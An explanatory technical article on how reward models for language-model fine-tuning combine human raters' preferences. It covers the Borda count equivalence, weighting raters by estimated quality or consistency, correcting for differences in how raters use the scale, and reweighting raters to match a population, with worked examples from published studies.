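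Here $m$ is the number of answers and $s_i$ is rater $i$'s effective share. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie. The theorem assumes that data are unlimited, that each answer has its own score, and that developers draw pairs uniformly at random from the list of answers. Individual raters need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The proof extends the two-answer argument. At the lowest loss, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate:

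$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this equality in 1929, in work on rating the players in a tournament. Because of it, developers end up using a voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views, as An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

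Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem with simulated raters, who compared options numbered from 0 to 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half of the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. Option 1 therefore has the highest average value, but its Borda count is only 55%, against about 90% for an option just under 0.8 that nobody dislikes. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value.

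### The colour example

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Because a majority rank blue first, it beats each other colour by three votes to two. Yet red wins the Borda count with 7 head-to-head votes, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, because all five people prefer red to green.

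To see what weights do here, let the red-first group have share $s$. Red beats green in everyone's ranking and beats blue in a fraction $s$ of the weighted rankings, so its average win rate against the other two colours is $(1+s)/2$. Blue beats both rivals in the remaining rankings, for an average of $1-s$. Green's average is $s/2$. Red is ahead of blue when

$$\frac{1+s}{2} > 1-s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac{1}{3}$$

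With equal weights, the red-first group has 40% of the total and red wins. Cutting its share to 30% flips the result.

| Colour | Average win rate at 40% | Average win rate at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | 65% |
| Blue | 60% | 70% |
| Green | 20% | 15% |

Solving for the scores puts red 0.31 above blue at a share of 40% and 0.16 below it at 30%. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the three colours equally often, the policy would answer red 95% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second.

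The score gap at 40% is also wrong, because it implies that 58% of the weighted pool prefers red to blue when only 40% does. Red's unanimous wins over green raise its score, and because each colour has only one score, they also raise red relative to blue. If an auditor finds that a reward model contradicts the majority on some pair, this arithmetic may be the cause, rather than bad ratings or missing groups.

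Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from the five people, fitted a reward model and tuned a policy against it with no KL penalty. The policy answered red with probability close to 1. When they removed green and repeated the experiment, red's probability fell to nearly zero and the policy favoured blue, although the five people's preferences between red and blue had not changed. They also tried a population whose preferences form a cycle, in which each colour beats one rival and loses to the other. All three colours tie under the Borda count, but the policy settled on green every time, apparently because of training noise.

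These experiments use one prompt and simulated raters, so they can't show how often such reversals occur in real pipelines. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary penalty would leave the policy between the pretrained model and the Borda winner. They use the results to argue for a different voting rule, which would choose blue in the first experiment.

### Which answers raters get to compare

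The choice of answers to compare can matter as much as the choice of raters. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda count relative to the responses a developer samples, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO depends on them in the same way. Suppose the red-first group has its original 40% share and the developer samples red and blue equally often. Red then wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. If the developer samples green less often than that, blue wins, even with the same raters and weights.

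Near-duplicates can have the same kind of effect. In the 30% case, blue wins until we add a second response that also recommends green in slightly different words. Red now beats both green responses in every ranking and blue in 30% of them, for a total of 2.3 out of 3. Blue beats all three other responses in 70% of rankings, for a total of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so red wins again. Adding one paraphrase of an answer that nobody ranks first has reversed the effect of a ten-point change in the weights. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises naturally with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Developers who compare weighting schemes should keep the set of responses fixed and group paraphrases before calculating anything.

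Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. This is a known weakness of the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues say it carries over to RLHF. If the three people who favor blue pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6 votes to green's 5 and red's 4, without any change in the weights.

The theorem also assumes that a reward model can score each answer independently, but real reward models calculate every score from the same parameters, so improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases where every rater prefers one answer to another, yet a simple linear reward model ranks them the wrong way round, which the Borda count could never do. These cases don't show how common the problem is, but they are a reason to test a planned change of weights directly. A developer can fit the reward model twice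 on the same comparisons, once with each set of weights, and compare the scores on contested prompts before tuning the policy.

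## Weighting raters by judged quality

Developers often set weights deliberately because some raters are careless or dishonest. Developers rarely have an answer key for every question, so they estimate each rater's quality from the ratings themselves, usually from how often that rater agrees with the others. This works well when the questions have correct answers, but on contested questions it reduces the weight of careful raters who hold minority views.

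### Estimating reliability from agreement

Suppose three raters answer a few hundred yes-or-no questions about drug doses, and the developer knows only how often each pair agrees. Two raters with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a_{12}$ satisfies

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Three pairs of raters give three such equations, with the raters' accuracies as the three unknowns. If raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. We can calculate this without looking up the correct doses. The calculation assumes that raters are right more often than wrong and that their mistakes are independent of each other. Under these assumptions, raters agree more than chance only because they tend to choose the correct answer, so a rater who agrees with the others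 more often is more accurate.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard version of this idea in 1979. It handles any number of raters and answers by repeating two steps:

1. Start with the most common answer to each item as a provisional truth. For each rater, estimate how often they give each answer when each provisional answer is correct.
2. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item, so that reliable raters count for more. Then return to step 1 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

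With two possible answers and a single accuracy $p_i$ for each rater, the second step is a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is the log-odds of being right:

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. If one 90% rater answers yes and two 60% raters answer no, yes wins by 2.20 to 0.81. If both answers were equally likely at the start, yes now has an 80% chance of being correct.

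Weighting raters by judged quality can work much better than a plain vote. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated annotators who sorted products into categories, a task with a right answer. The Dawid–Skene procedure, which estimates each annotator's error rates, recovered the true labels much better than majority voting, and its labels also trained a better classifier. A simpler rule that weighted each vote by a running reliability score barely improved on the majority. A developer who wants the larger gain therefore has to estimate error rates properly.

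MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, is a variant designed to find spammers, people who click through the work without doing it. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) describes it as assigning each rater a competence $\theta$. The rater gives the correct answer with probability $\theta$ and otherwise draws an answer from a personal spamming pattern, such as nearly always choosing "no". The software estimates the competences, the patterns and the correct answers together. The model cannot represent someone who reads the item carefully and disagrees. If a rater's spamming pattern is an even split between two answers, 60% accuracy corresponds to a competence of only 0.2, so the model treats this rater as spamming on 80% of items.

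CrowdTruth goes some way toward allowing for disagreement. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, start from the idea that ambiguous items and badly designed answer options also cause disagreement, so raters shouldn't take all the blame. They turn each rater's answer to an item into a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each option chosen, and measure how similar two lists are on a scale from 0 to 1. A rater's quality is the product of two averages:

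$$\text{quality}_i = \text{agreement with other individuals}_i \times \text{agreement with everyone else combined}_i$$

Both averages give less weight to items on which raters disagree. A worker therefore loses little for dissenting on such an item, as *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) explains, but the score still measures agreement. The first average also gives less weight to agreement with low-quality raters. Item quality and rater quality depend on each other, so the software starts every score at 1 and recalculates them all until they stop changing.

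### Seven raters against three

Suppose ten raters answer contested questions that have no correct answers. Seven share a view, and the other three differ from them on 40% of items. All ten are equally careful and click the wrong button 5% of the time. The method treats the majority's view as the provisional truth, so the seven get an estimated accuracy of 0.95. The three match that view on most of the 60% of items where they share it, and on a few of the rest by misclicking, so their estimated accuracy is only 0.59 (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05).

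| | Seven raters | Three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds weight of each | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Total weight | 20.6 | 1.2 |
| Share of raters | 70% | 30% |
| Share of weight | 94% | 6% |

The three have lost four fifths of their influence, although they made no more mistakes than anyone else. If a developer uses these weights in the training loss, a reward model fitted to the contested items will give the majority's answer a 94% chance of being chosen, instead of 70%. Training on the inferred labels removes the minority's view entirely. The procedure treats a 70 to 30 split as settled, because multiplying the odds for all ten raters gives about 265 million to one in favor of the majority's answer.

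The penalty grows quickly with disagreement. Three raters who differed on only 20% of items would keep about 15% of the weight. If they differed on half, their estimated accuracy would be 0.5 and their weight zero. If they differed on more than half, their weight would be negative, and their votes would count as evidence for the opposite answer.

Other formulas reduce the three raters' weight less. Weighting each rater by agreement rate (0.95 or 0.60) would leave the three with 21% of the total weight. If raters make no accidental errors and both answers are equally common overall, the CrowdTruth scores settle at about 0.90 for each of the seven and 0.60 for each of the three, which leaves the three with 22%. But all these methods rank the same three people lowest, so a developer who uses the scores to remove raters will remove them first.

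The raw ratings contain evidence that the three are not careless. If they were 60% accurate and made independent mistakes, any two of them would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But they share a view and each make mistakes on 5% of items, so any two agree about 90% of the time. Developers can compare the expected and actual agreement rates before applying any weights. Spammers who always click the same option also agree with each other, so it also helps to check that the low scorers' answers vary from item to item.

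### What spam filters remove

Fleisig and colleagues tested these methods on real spam. They needed datasets in which several people answered every item and someone had already identified the spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were usable.

| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harmful language in conversations with AI | Workers' opinions of their working conditions |
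| Items | 350, on a 3-point scale | 16, on a 7-point scale |
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spam | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

They scored every rater by MACE competence, by CrowdTruth quality and by average pairwise agreement with the other raters (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance). A fourth method assigned scores at random. They then removed raters one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, and compared the remaining data with the answers of the raters not marked as spam.

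On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method classified raters more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine rater subtracts one, so at every cutoff each method had removed at least as many genuine raters as spammers. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were more accurate than removing nobody when they removed less than 10% of raters, and were most accurate at 2 to 4%. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody.

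The average labels follow a similar pattern. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing less than about 5% of raters is best, and that beyond this every method moves the average label away from the genuine raters' average. CrowdTruth moved it fastest on DICES-350 and also reduced the variety of answers the most. Although CrowdTruth was built to respect ambiguity, Fleisig and colleagues used only its rater scores, which still rank people by agreement.

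This kind of filtering starts to do harm at the 5% limit, which is about 6 people removed from DICES-350 and 10 from the survey. Even a perfect filter that stopped there would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in the first dataset and 30 of the 40 in the second.

The filters do badly because real spammers behave differently from the ones the methods were designed to catch. Most had scores and answer patterns within the normal range for genuine raters. The few who stood out were less random than genuine raters, because they gave almost the same answer every time. This can give a spammer a higher agreement score than a genuine rater. If 60% of genuine raters answer "no" to each question, someone who always clicks "no" agrees with a randomly chosen genuine rater 60% of the time, while two genuine raters who answer independently agree only 52% of the time.

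Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this with artificial spammers. All three methods were good at finding spammers who clicked at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them on DICES-350, where its spamming patterns can represent a fixed answer, but failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so a rater who always gave it appeared to be always right.

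The study's two datasets are a narrow basis for a precise cutoff, and the spammer labels may contain mistakes. The study also didn't train a reward model. But it does show that a filter based on agreement can make data on subjective questions worse while appearing to clean it. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as time spent on the task and test questions with known answers.

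### Checking raters against themselves

A developer can also check whether each rater's own judgments are consistent. This seems fairer to minorities, since someone can hold an unusual view consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make such checks before deciding how to combine ratings, because many ratings may not express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

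Ghafouri and colleagues use two datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Inconsistency appeared high in both, with the median PRISM rater giving scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of similar pairs and the median PluriHarms rater doing so on 37%. But of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs the researchers examined further, only 65 had the same prompt and the same response. In the other 71, the prompt or the response differed, so different scores may have been appropriate.

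The cleanest evidence is 44 cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model twice and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories.

| Category | Example | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no preference behind the score) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
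| Constructed preference (put together on the spot) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact (a failure of the task) | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, still unsettled | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

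All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or factual questions, not matters of taste or values. This is partly because the researchers used the label only where they couldn't imagine a real preference, but it limits what the category can justify. Excluding non-attitudes would mostly remove scores for small talk, which have little to do with the model's viewpoint. For value-laden topics, the taxonomy's remedy is mostly to ask better questions.

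PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared similar ones. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. On pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. But equivalence is a matter of judgment, and many raters may have seen a difference between the two reactor prompts, whose average scores were 15 points apart.

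To score individual raters, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then calculated, for each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts,

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as in a random set of the same size, and a low ratio suggests a stable attitude to the theme. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than raters above it. The correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65. Most raters had ratios below 1, and raters didn't fall into separate good and bad groups.

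Filtering by this ratio would therefore make the data stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues put the shift at more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size and rate the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

They also report that filtering raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their simulation drew five raters at a time and counted a score above 50 as a vote for harmful. According to the appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure fits the sum of the two, 28, if there were 150 prompts. In that case, keeping only the more consistent raters flips the verdict for about 11%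 of prompts.

An audit of rater demographics would probably miss this shift. Age, education, politics and other background variables explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were. A developer could remove the inconsistent half of the raters, find that each demographic group's share had hardly changed, and still end up with a model that refuses more requests.

### Whether strict raters look consistent by construction

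The finding that consistent raters are stricter may have a flaw. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to vary, so their scores could look stable whatever they think.

The ratio corrects for the simplest version of this problem, in which a rater squeezes every score into the range from 90 to 100. The variance within themes and the variance of random sets shrink by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the correction fails when the scale cuts scores off. Suppose two raters would rank ten prompts in the same order, and both give 0 to the five harmless ones. The lenient rater gives the five harmful ones 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The strict rater would score each of these 60 points higher, but the scale ends at 100, so all five get 100. On the harmful theme, the lenient rater's ratio is about 0.2 and the strict rater's is 0. The strict rater looks perfectly consistent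 only because the scale has no scores above 100 to show the differences between the harmful prompts.

This doesn't happen with every set of prompts. The cutoff also reduces the variance of the random sets, and with some spreads of scores the strict rater comes out slightly less consistent than the lenient one. The end of the scale could still account for some of the correlation, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much.

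The ratio also penalizes raters for noticing differences within a theme. One PluriHarms pair has two versions of a question about household items used for self-injury, one of which adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that this version should get a lower harm score. A rater who follows that reasoning has more variance within the self-harm theme than one who scores every mention of self-injury at 90. So a low ratio may measure how little a rater considers context, which would also explain why raters with low ratios tend to be stricter.

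A better test would ask raters which of two prompts is more harmful and repeat the question later, since a choice between two options has no extreme ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 80% will often score anywhere from 70 to 90%, so the test can identify people who answer almost at random but isn't precise enough to support finely graded weights.

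Their appendix nevertheless proposes multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score. They didn't train a reward model this way, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves one. So far, the argument for it is that unstable answers contain less information. This is plausible for greetings, but it hasn't been shown for values.

### Correcting the scale and keeping the rater

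Raters who look unreliable may simply use the scale differently. One person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this while keeping everyone's judgments. A shared reward model first gives each response a score $r$. PEBS then estimates how rater $j$ converts that score into a personal rating:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ shows how much the rater stretches or compresses the scale, and the offset $\beta_j$ shows how high the rater scores in general. A few ratings aren't enough to estimate these two numbers well, so PEBS moves each rater's estimate toward the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

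$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true offsets across raters, and $V$ is the variance of the error in estimating this rater's offset. Suppose $\tau^2$ is 100 and the noise in a single rating has a variance of 400. After 4 ratings, $V$ is 100 and $\omega$ is 0.5, so PEBS treats a rater who seems to score 20 points below average as scoring 10 below. After 36 ratings, $\omega$ is 0.9, and PEBS would treat a rater with the same apparent offset as scoring 18 below.

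On PRISM, this correction reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's held-out scores from 25.52 to 23.33 points, or 8.58%, compared with using one conversion for all 1,394 raters. Fitting each rater separately, without moving anyone toward the average, gave an error of 23.73 points. The correction improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%. Raters with few ratings move furthest toward the average, and Raj notes that this could harm underrepresented groups if their members supply few ratings each. He recommends auditing minority raters where unusual views matter. Correcting by group instead of by person wouldn't work on PRISM, because none of six background characteristics explained more than 2% of the variation in slopes or offsets.

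The correction doesn't change which response the reward model prefers. As long as the slope is positive, the response with the higher score stays ahead, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without PEBS. The benefit is smaller for training on comparisons than the headline figure suggests, because correcting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and an offset cancels when the same rater scores both responses in a pair. Only the slope affects the size of the gap between the scores. Scale correction is therefore most useful when a pipeline trains on numerical scores or multiplies the loss by preference strength, as NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference did. In those pipelines, it could keep raters who avoid extreme scores from losing influence.

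A rater's offset can also reflect an opinion. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the formula doesn't separate a habit of giving high numbers from a belief that the prompts are dangerous. PEBS keeps each rater's offset to predict that rater's scores, but if a developer subtracts the offsets before pooling everyone's scores, strict and lenient raters will appear to agree about how harmful the prompts are on average.

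### Learning weights from a target set

The newest approach, described by Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, weights each training example instead of scoring raters. They look for the weights that make the finished reward model do best on a small, carefully selected target set. They first train a model with all weights equal and measure its loss on the target set. Then they calculate how that loss would change if each training example counted slightly more. They increase the weights of examples that would lower the loss, decrease the weights of those that would raise it, and repeat the process.

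The main training set was 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site where people compare AI models. One target set contained science, mathematics and coding questions labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. On separate test questions of this kind, the reward model's loss was 0.6631 with equal weights, only slightly better than the 0.69 expected from guessing, and 0.5572 with learned weights. In another experiment, the method largely undid the damage from mixing in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

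Driss and colleagues also extended the weighting to new data by training a simple formula that predicts an example's weight from the text of the prompt and the two responses. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model still helped when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, so the compute-intensive step of learning the weights doesn't have to be repeated at full size.

They describe the method as reducing "subjective decision-making", since nobody has to define good data in advance. But the developer still makes that decision by choosing the target set. Suppose 55% of the comparisons about assisted dying favor permission, and the developer picks a target set in which 80% do. Loss on the target set is lowest when the weighted pool also favors permission 80% of the time, which requires each comparison that favors permission to count 3.3 times as much as each one that favors prohibition.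 The method would find these weights automatically, without anyone judging that the raters who favor prohibition were careless. A few hundred target examples would then outweigh the opinions of a very large pool.

Driss and colleagues tested only technical questions and a selection of expert-level prompts from Arena, and they didn't measure effects on viewpoints. Several of them work at Arena or Hiddenweights, so independent replication would be useful. Their results support the method for technical subjects, where outsiders can check the target labels. On contested subjects, developers should publish the target set and say who chose it, because the set influences the result more than the instructions to raters do.

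### When each method is defensible

Weights from Dawid–Skene, MACE and similar methods are defensible for items with correct answers, provided that raters make their mistakes independently and the developer doesn't use the same weights on contested questions. CrowdTruth is useful for finding ambiguous items, but its rater scores are a poor basis for removing people from a subjective task.

The best grounds for removing a rater as a spammer are failed test questions with undisputed answers, or a long run of identical clicks on items that clearly differ. If a developer has only the pattern of answers, the evidence supports removing less than 5% of raters, with a person reviewing each case. On contested topics, the developer should also compare the share of ratings on each side before and after the removals. A large change is a reason to reinstate the removed raters until someone has read what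 they wrote.

Repeating questions is a reasonable way to find raters who answer at random, and if nobody answers an item consistently, the item needs rewriting. Weighting raters by their variance within a theme is hard to defend until someone has ruled out that the variance comes from the scale or from attention to context. Scale correction suits pipelines that use numerical scores, if the developer has reason to treat the differences between raters as scoring habits. Otherwise it is safer to ask raters for direct comparisons, which have no offset to correct.

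Learned weights are easiest to justify when the target labels come from an answer key. They also suit a company that openly wants the model to follow the company's judgment, as InstructGPT's developers did. If the aim is to represent the public, the target labels have to come from a sample of the public, and the developer still has to decide which public to represent and how to sample it.

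## Weighting raters to match a population

When feedback is supposed to represent a population, a developer can adjust raters' weights until each group's share of the training loss matches its share of that population. This makes some people's choices count several times as much as others', which adds noise, so the adjustment is worth making only if the mix of raters changes the finished model.

### Whether the mix of raters matters

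In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (how well a response recognizes the user's emotions), for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The responses came from the same pool of 1,761 prompt-response pairs for everyone, so differences between the groups' ratings didn't come from participants choosing different topics.

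The groups' ratings differed somewhat. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, which sound larger than the differences in ratings. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a comparable man has a 45% chance. If a White rater has a 50% chance of calling a response emotionally aware, a comparable Black rater has a 59% chance.

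In their first experiment, the researchers used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from each group in a pair. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the results, and pooled the differences.

| Comparison | Quality | Pooled difference |
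|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness (scored 0 or 1) | 0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness (scored 0 or 1) | 0.046 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity (scored from 0 to 1) | −0.035 |

Training on liberals' ratings produced about five more emotionally aware responses per hundred than training on conservatives' ratings. All three differences were statistically significant but modest. In a later experiment, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings.

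The scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. Black and conservative participants had given the original responses higher marks for this quality, so they may count more kinds of response as emotionally aware. A model that learned their standard perfectly could get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini as a result. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time on average, but this doesn't measure how often Black or conservative raters would agree. The experiment shows that different groups' ratings lead to different models, but it can't show which model is better.

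Using seven models also makes the result look more certain than it is. Only 138 participants were Black, so each side of the ethnicity comparison had at most 690 emotional awareness ratings. All seven models learned from the same people, so pooling the models can't show what another 138 people would have produced. Training models on two random halves of the same group and measuring how far they differed would have been a useful check. Conservatives made up only 19% of the sample, and the researchers acknowledge that two rich Western countries are a narrow base.

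*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more countries and topics. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts for six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants scored the answers on a slider from 1 to 100.

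Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one of these models for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups from the US sample, found the model each group had rated highest, and calculated how the wider sample had rated that model. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 White people tended to produce higher average ratings across the population than representative groups of the same size, but non-White people were worse off, which a developer who checks only the average would miss.

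Raters' opinions might also affect a model through conversations unrelated to those opinions. Researchers tested this with PRISM in a small experiment, posted on an online forum without peer review. They trained four copies of a model with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 comparisons from one country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico), using only conversations in which participants could choose any topic. They compared the models' answers to opinion survey questions with the answers of people in each country. No model matched its own country reliably better than it matched the others. The US and UK models differed slightly in style, for example in how many colons they used, but a classifier could tell their texts apart only 53% of the time. A larger model or more data might give a different result. For now, there is better evidence that raters' views matter when the prompts elicit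 them.

### Filling quotas

The simplest remedy is to recruit raters in the right proportions. A developer sets a quota for each group, such as women or people over 65, and stops accepting members of a group once its quota is full. The developer can then give every rater the same weight.

Kirk and colleagues matched their US and UK samples to census figures this way, but only on age, ethnicity and gender, because those were the variables Prolific offered. They partly corrected for the skew that remained. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies to keep countries with many online workers from dominating. The full dataset still contains too many White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

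Meeting each quota separately doesn't guarantee the right combinations of attributes. Suppose half of a population is religious, half has a degree, and religious people are as likely as anyone else to have one. A panel of 50 religious people without degrees and 50 secular graduates meets both quotas but has no religious graduates. Setting quotas for combinations would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Seven attributes with three categories each produce 2,187 combinations, more than the number of people in PRISM.

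### Weighting by population share

If the ratings already exist, the developer can correct the proportions with weights. Each rater's weight is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool:

$$w_g = \frac{\text{population share of group } g}{\text{pool share of group } g}$$

Suppose a pool has 800 secular and 200 religious raters, and the target population is half secular and half religious. Each secular rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each religious rater gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 500. The developer still has to divide each rater's loss by their number of comparisons.

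The weighted pool gives less precise results than 1,000 equally weighted raters would. If raters answer independently and their answers vary equally, the variance of a weighted average is the variance of one answer times $\sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. For an unweighted average of $n$ raters, the multiplier is $1/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

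$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}562.5} = 640$$

The developer has paid for 1,000 raters but gets only as much information as 640 would provide. The loss grows quickly as one group becomes scarcer. The table shows the effect of weighting two groups so that each counts for half.

| Raters in each group | Weight of each rater in the smaller group | Effective sample size |
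|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 800 and 200 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 950 and 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 990 and 10 | 50 | 40 |

Whether weighting is worth the loss of precision depends on how much the groups disagree. In the earlier assisted dying example, 80% of secular raters and 30% of religious ones prefer the permissive answer, so the unweighted pool prefers it 70% of the time and the target population 55%. Weighting removes this error of 15 percentage points. It also raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.0 points for a question that splits raters about evenly, but that increase is small compared with the error removed.

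But if the groups prefer that answer 56% and 54% of the time, the unweighted pool is biased by only 0.6 points. Weighting then raises the typical total error, counting both bias and noise, from about 1.7 points to 2.0.

Weighted estimates are less precise for individual topics, because fewer people rate each one. If 40 secular and 10 religious raters judged the prompts on assisted dying, weighting the two groups equally would give an effective sample of 32 and a standard error of about 9 points. The ten religious raters would then have half the influence on a question where tuning can turn an error of a few points into a reversal, as the earlier calculations showed.

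A developer can limit this by capping the weights, but the small group then falls short of its target share. In the original pool of 1,000, capping the religious raters' weight at 1.5 raises the effective sample size from 640 to 839 but lowers their share of the total weight from 50% to 37.5%.

Weighting can't add opinions that no rater holds. It also works only if the members of a group who signed up resemble those who didn't. If the 10 religious raters are all young and work online, giving each a weight of 50 amplifies the opinions of young online workers. Kirk and colleagues warn that even their participants are English-speaking online workers, whose incentives may differ from other people's.

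### Drawing a panel by lottery

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public consider a policy question, have a similar problem with volunteers. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) write that this selection process, known as sortition, should produce a panel that represents the population and give volunteers equal chances of being chosen. These aims conflict because some groups volunteer more often than others. To choose 50 secular and 50 religious members from a pool of 800 secular and 200 religious volunteers, an organizer has to give each secular volunteer a 6.25% chance and each religious volunteer a 25% chance.

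With several quotas, many lotteries can produce acceptable panels, but some would give certain volunteers almost no chance of selection. A procedure called LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then raises the second-lowest as far as possible without reducing the lowest, and so on. Two volunteers who match on every quota attribute get the same chance.

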